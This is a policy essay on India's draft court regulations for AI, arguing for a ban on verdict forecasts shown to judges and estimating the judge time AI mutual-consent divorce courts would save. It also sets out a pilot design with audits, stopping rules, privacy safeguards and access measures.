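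The alternative to a ban is to let judges see forecasts but require them to show both sides the same document, including the reasons for the forecast and the system's past error rates. Judges already form first impressions from the papers, and lawyers have to guess them. A disclosed forecast would at least give lawyers something specific to challenge. The notice of AI use that regulation 43 requires would not be enough, because knowing that a forecast exists is much less useful to the parties than seeing it.

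Banning courts from predicting verdicts won't stop others from doing so. The legal search engine Indian Kanoon already offers paying users a tool called Case Predict AI. Banks that bring thousands of claims can afford such tools and can compare the forecasts with their own records. Most borrowers can't afford the tools and have no such records. A free forecast from the court would narrow that gap.

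Disclosure works best for people who can respond to it. A company with a good lawyer can show that the system overlooked a payment. A man accused of dishonouring a cheque could go to prison and may not have a lawyer. He would have to answer the complainant, the statutory presumption of a debt and a page of fluent machine reasoning. The forecast would in effect add a second presumption to the one Parliament created, without any legislature's approval.

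*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, raises an objection of principle, arguing that text written in the style of a judgment is not necessarily a legitimate interpretation of the law. It calls the practice "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive front with nothing behind it. The objection is strongest against a machine that decides cases. A judge who reads a forecast and rejects it for good reasons has still interpreted the law, though the experiments on anchoring make it hard to be sure that the forecast had no effect.

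Forecasts could also influence the judgments on which developers train later versions of the system. If judges tended to follow the forecasts, more judgments would match them, and the system's measured accuracy would rise even if the decisions were no better. Defences that the early versions underrated, such as the argument that a lender cannot explain where the money came from, might slowly stop succeeding.

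On present evidence, the ban is the better rule for forecasts given to judges. The forecasts have not been shown to work on these three kinds of case, and a wrong one could influence the verdict even after disclosure. The case for a ban is weaker for forecasts given only to the parties. Many cheque cases settle, and a complainant and accused who expected the same result might settle sooner. However, an accused with a sound but unusual defence might see "conviction, 85%" and pay to settle. The proviso as drafted would probably prevent courts from offering forecasts even to the parties, since court-arranged mediation is likely to count as a court process.

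Bagchi wants shorter arguments, and courts could get much of that benefit without predicting the verdict. The draft allows AI to summarise documents and find precedents, with a court's approval and human checks. In a cheque case, software could prepare a one-page sheet showing that both sides accept the signature, the bank's refusal to pay and the date of the demand, and disagree only about whether the accused repaid ₹200,000 in cash. Both lawyers could correct the sheet before the hearing, so that argument could start with the disputed repayment.

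## How much time it would save and how to test it

AI divorce courts would probably free less than 1% of the working time of India's trial judges. The estimate is rough because nobody seems to have published a national count of mutual-consent petitions or timed their hearings. The time saved would be the number of petitions multiplied by the hearings each one needs and the minutes each hearing takes, minus the time judges would still spend on referred cases and on reviewing the system's work.

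### Counting the petitions

India's 812 family courts received 825,502 cases in 2023, finished 826,889 and had 1,143,915 pending, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Family Courts* (2024). These totals leave out Delhi, which reported 22,664 new cases the year before. They also combine mutual-consent petitions with contested divorces, maintenance claims and all other family court cases.

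A newspaper total for 2024 is less reliable. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat 4th in country in family court cases* (2025) puts new cases at 643,000 nationally but gives two figures for Uttar Pradesh, about 188,000 and 288,000. With the larger figure, cases in the eight states it lists add up to more than the national total.

Local figures suggest that divorces make up a little under half of family court work. Asianet Newsable reports 30,647 new cases in Kerala in 2024, apparently all divorce petitions, which is 43% of the 71,201 family court cases that Gujarat Samachar gives for the state. Ahmedabad's family court registered about 10,200 divorce cases and 10,300 maintenance and domestic violence cases between 2024 and March 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Over 10,000 divorce petitions filed in Ahmedabad Family Court in two years* (2026).

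It is much less clear how many of these divorces are by mutual consent. Couples in Bhopal filed about 150 joint petitions a month in 2024–25, up from 100 before 2020 (Gupta, 2025, *Matrimonial sites, social media emerge as primary cause for domestic discord*). Pune had 3,152 in 20 months around the Covid lockdown, or 158 a month (Urunkar, *Pune*).

*Couples prefer mutual consent for getting divorce, says data* (Upadhyay, 2024) reports that of about 35 divorces the Chandigarh court decided in the first half of 2024, 32 were by mutual consent. These figures are less decisive than they look, because spouses filed 590 matrimonial cases in those six months and most of the contested ones would have been far from a decision.

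If 45% of about 850,000 family court cases are divorces, and between 20% and 60% of those are by mutual consent, couples file between 75,000 and 230,000 joint petitions a year. District judges hear additional petitions in places without a family court, such as Chandigarh, so the upper limit could be 300,000. Reaching 300,000 would take 167 cities with Bhopal's caseload, so the true number is probably in the lower half of the range.

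### From petitions to judge hours

The family court totals give a rough upper limit on how long hearings last. Each court finished about 1,018 cases in 2023. If each had one judge who sat six hours a day for 220 days, that judge had an average of 78 minutes per case, including contested cases. A mutual-consent divorce presumably takes less time.

The table is an illustration based on these limits. It assumes that the system refers 12% of couples to a judge, as in the earlier consent-screening example, and that those cases take as long as they do now.

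| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint petitions a year | 75,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Hearings per petition | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes per hearing | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Judge hours spent now | 25,000 | 112,500 | 375,000 |
| Hours saved if judges see only referred couples | 22,000 | 99,000 | 330,000 |
| Share of all trial judges' time | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Minutes to hear and review each other couple | 15 | 20 | 30 |
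| Hours saved if judges hear every couple | 5,500 | 55,000 | 198,000 |
| Share of all trial judges' time | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The shares are based on the number of judges. In December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2026), the upper house of Parliament, that 4,855 of India's 25,886 trial judge posts were vacant. The 21,031 judges in the filled posts would work about 27.8 million hours a year on the same assumptions.

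In the middle case, a system without judges would do the work of 75 judges. The version the draft Regulations allow, in which a judge hears every couple and signs, would do the work of about 42. Filling the vacant posts would add 65 times as many hours as the system without judges would.

The effect on the backlog would be similarly small. In the middle estimate, a year's joint petitions equal 0.3% of the 49.9 million cases pending in the trial courts. Even all the cases pending in family courts come to only about 2.3%.

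The saving would be noticeable in the family courts, since 99,000 hours is about 9% of their judges' time. A wife waiting for a maintenance order might get an earlier date. But the benefit would vary a lot from place to place. The Orissa High Court's *Institution, Disposal & Pendency of Cases in the Family Courts* (2026) records that the three family courts in Khurda finished 536 cases in April and May and still had 6,559 pending. The court in Sonepur received nine cases in those two months and finished none, so agreed divorces are unlikely to be causing a shortage of judge time there.

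### The couple's own time

Saving judges' time would not necessarily get couples divorced sooner. Without a waiver, a faster court could have saved the couple in the earlier example at most 12 of the 196 days, because the law required the rest.

Some couples probably also wait for the court. Over 20 months, couples filed 3,152 mutual-consent cases in Pune's family court and the court finished 1,912, although the lockdown may explain much of the gap.

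Couples could save more in travel and lost wages. The Ministry of Law and Justice says that traveling to another city for court dates puts a heavy burden on families. If 150,000 couples a year each attend three hearings, the spouses make 900,000 individual trips. Pratap reports in *Technology can undermine justice if poorly designed* that Justice Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court argued at the Jabalpur conclave that online dispute resolution, which lets people negotiate, mediate and exchange documents over the internet, spares them travel and missed work. But video hearings, which family courts can already use, would eliminate most of those trips without AI.

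### A pilot, step by step

A pilot should start with couples who have no children, no dispute over property and a lawyer each. A mistake in these cases does less damage than in most, and a frightened spouse can tell their lawyer. But good results would reveal little about couples with children or without lawyers, so the court would have to test those cases separately.

Regulation 35 of the Supreme Court of India's draft would first require the developer or the court to submit an assessment of the system's training data, security and risk of bias or hallucination. The court could then try the system on old case files. It would need approval to use personal data, and regulation 48 would require it to anonymise the files as far as it can without making them useless. If this removed surnames, the court could not test whether the system notices two spellings of the same surname.

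Invented files would avoid the privacy problem. Testers could also plant faults in a few hundred files, such as a wedding two months before the petition, a missing signature, or a husband and wife who describe different settlements. This would make the test harder, because a program could not score well by approving everything.

Next, the system would run alongside judges on real cases. It would interview couples who volunteered and recommend either a decree or a referral. The judge would decide as usual without seeing the recommendation, so automation bias would not affect the comparison.

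Regulation 36 provides for this kind of controlled testing. It requires a time limit and written measures of accuracy, reliability and fairness, among others, and forbids the court to use the test outputs in any actual decision. The ban is a sensible protection against wrong recommendations, but read literally, it would also stop the judge from acting on a transcript in which a wife says her husband has threatened her, which would be dangerous. A counsellor should therefore be present during the interviews to speak to her and inform the judge directly, and the final Regulations should make an exception for threats.

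When the judge and the system disagree, either could be wrong, so two judges from other courts should review the file without knowing which answer came from the software. This review won't find coercion that both the judge and the system missed. To find that, a counsellor would have to speak privately to a random sample of spouses some weeks later, when some might be readier to talk. But counsellors are scarce. Half the marriage counsellor posts at Nagpur's family court were vacant when divorce filings there rose from 2,596 to 3,952 in a year, according to The Hitavada's *Weakening ties* (2026).

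If the parallel run goes well, the high court's AI committee could approve AI-drafted decrees. The judge would hear the couple, check the draft against the file, and sign or refuse. The court should assign couples at random to judges with and without the drafts and time both groups. That would replace the guesses in the table above with measurements and show whether judges who have a draft ask fewer questions.

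### What an audit can prove

The court should then audit a random sample of the signed decrees. If auditors check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, but they can't claim much more than that. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 decrees would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives the approximate rate. The last column applies that rate to the middle estimate of 150,000 petitions a year.

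| Decrees checked, with no errors found | Error rate the audit can't rule out | Wrong decrees a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 450 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

One error in a sample of 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The fault in the English portal affected perhaps one application in 750, and a sample of 300 would miss a fault that rare about two times in three.

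These limits also assume that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the true error rate could be as high as 2% even after 300 checks find no errors. Auditors who read only the papers would easily spot an impossible date but might miss nearly every coerced spouse, so they also need to interview the spouses in the sample privately.

One city would not have enough cases for a strong result. Couples in Bhopal file about 1,800 joint petitions a year. If a fifth of them met the pilot's conditions, the court would have 360 cases a year. It could check 300 in ten months, but 3,000 would take more than eight years. Ten cities of that size could check 3,000 in ten months if they all used the same version of the system. The courts would have to restart the count after a major update, because the earlier checks would be of software they no longer use.

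Regulation 38 requires an audit at least once a year, which is not often enough for a pilot. A fault that appeared just after one audit could affect a year's decrees before the next audit, so the committee should use its power to order them more often, perhaps monthly.

The audits must also be in-house, and the court may not give the source code or datasets to outsiders for an audit elsewhere. This protects couples' privacy, but it leaves courts to audit a project they chose themselves. Judges and statisticians from another state's high court could do the audit on the premises, which the wording seems to allow.

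### When to stop

The court should publish its stopping rules before the pilot begins, while nobody yet has a result to defend. Reasonable ones would be:

- If a spouse turns out not to have agreed, the court pauses all AI-prepared decrees until it knows what went wrong.
- If two errors have the same cause, staff search every earlier decree for it.
- If the system refers speakers of one language twice as often as speakers of another, the court stops using it in the affected language and investigates.
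- If judges typically spend less than five minutes on a couple, the court treats this as a sign that they are signing without checking.
- If judges save less than ten minutes per petition after a year, the pilot ends because the gain is too small.

The first rule is strict, since judges without AI also miss coerced spouses. It requires only a pause, and the court could resume if the judges working without drafts had missed as many. But a pilot of a few hundred couples may include only a handful of coerced spouses, too few to compare the groups fairly.

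Other parts of Chapter V would help the court apply these rules. Under regulation 39, the officer supervising the system must immediately report any error with possible legal consequences. Staff record each incident in a database and share what they learn with other high courts. The draft counts an event as an incident if it creates a substantial risk of harm, so a wrong decree that a judge catches before signing could qualify. Recording these near misses would reveal problems sooner than counting wrongly granted divorces.

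The AI register under regulation 37 would list each system's purpose, supplier, audits and incidents. Courts may restrict public access to protect data or security, so outsiders might see little of it. An annual report under regulation 45, published on the high court's website, must at least summarise the audits and incidents.

Regulation 42 requires a manual fallback for when a system fails. Most couples could wait a few days for a repair, but a joint petition expires after 18 months, so an outage on the last day could force a couple to start again. The court should accept a paper request for the second motion at any time. It should also keep enough judges familiar with these cases to take over all of them.

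### Repairing a wrong decree

Some wrong decrees will get past every check and may stand for a long time. The Delhi High Court (2025) set aside one that had stood for 14 months because it lacked a joint petition.

If a court later cancels a divorce decree, one of the spouses may already have remarried. Section 15 of the Hindu Marriage Act allows remarriage at once if there is no right of appeal, as is usual after a mutual-consent decree. Cancelling the decree revives the first marriage and makes the second void. Section 16 treats children of a void marriage as legitimate, but the new husband or wife is no longer married.

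A short delay before the decree would prevent some of this harm, and might also have given the court time to catch the mistake in the *Williams* case. The judge could hear the couple, then wait two weeks before signing. During those two weeks, the court would tell each spouse separately that the decree was coming, using contact details it had checked itself, and either spouse could still withdraw.

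After a remarriage, the remedy should depend on the error. If both spouses wanted the divorce and the system misread a date, Parliament could let the decree stand unless one of them objects within a fixed time, much as the English High Court did. A wife who never agreed should be able to cancel the decree, at least where her husband arranged the deception, even though this would hurt a second wife who knew nothing about it. If neither spouse was to blame, cancelling the divorce is harder to justify, and compensation might be fairer.

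The draft has no compensation scheme. Regulation 46 would require suppliers to protect the court from liability for defects and to agree in their contracts who pays for harm to litigants. A wronged spouse would still have to bring a claim.

### Keeping the interviews private

A system that asks spouses where they sleep and whether anyone has threatened them would hold very sensitive records. In his speech at the conclave, Kogje named data privacy breaches among the risks of AI, according to Pratap and Nath.

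Under the draft, courts could send parties' personal information to an outside computer system only with written authorisation. Contracts would have to require suppliers to keep the information on court premises or in a sovereign cloud, and suppliers could not retrain their models on it without the AI committee's written approval. If two systems do the same job, the court should prefer the one that needs less personal data. These rules may exclude some of the strongest commercial models unless their developers agree to install them on servers the court accepts.

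Data minimisation, the draft's principle that courts keep no more personal data than they need, can make mistakes harder to correct. A wronged spouse may not learn of the divorce for months, as happened to the wife in the impostor case, or may go to court only years later. If the court has deleted the recordings by then, the judge won't have the best evidence of what each spouse said. Keeping them for five years, encrypted and with a log of everyone who opens them, seems a reasonable compromise.

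The court may most need to hide a recording from the other spouse. Parties can normally see the evidence in their case, so a violent husband might ask for the recording of his wife's interview. The judge should seal interview recordings by default. If the husband disputes his wife's account, the judge could tell him the substance of what she said once she is safe, because he must be able to answer it.

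### Couples without a phone or a lawyer

A 24-hour online service is most useful to people who have their own device and can read the questions. Under Regulation 13, courts are not to create or widen digital divides, and two judges at the conclave gave similar warnings. Kogje said AI must not put new barriers between ordinary people and justice (Pahwa, 2026, *AI Must Not Create New Barriers For Common Man To Access Justice*).

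Karia wanted online dispute resolution to be hybrid by design, so that it did not exclude marginalised or disabled people. Pratap reports that Karia also asked for equal bargaining power, informed consent and continuous human oversight, and said such a system must never become "a fast lane for an unfair outcome". His conditions would suit an AI divorce court well. Informed consent, which he contrasted with blind compliance, would be especially important because a wife could tap "agree" on a screen she can't read.

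Such people could get help at e-Sewa Kendras, centres in court buildings where staff assist with electronic filing. Courts had set up 880 of them by early 2024. In a centre with a private room, each spouse could hear the questions aloud and answer by voice. But the centres presumably keep office hours, so the people using the service at night would still mainly be those with phones.

Kogje also suggested widening access with AI tools that help people find the right court and assemble their documents without relying entirely on intermediaries, as long as the tools keep general information separate from legal advice. Such a tool could reduce what a poor couple pays to have papers prepared, and it would not need to decide their case.

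Because the first pilot would take only couples with lawyers, it could leave poorer couples waiting for years while others got quick dates. The court could reduce this gap by giving legal aid lawyers to couples who want to join. It should also keep accepting paper petitions and use some of the judge hours it saves to hear them just as soon. Staff should record how many people start an online petition and give up, along with their sex, language and any disability, and telephone some of them to ask why they stopped.
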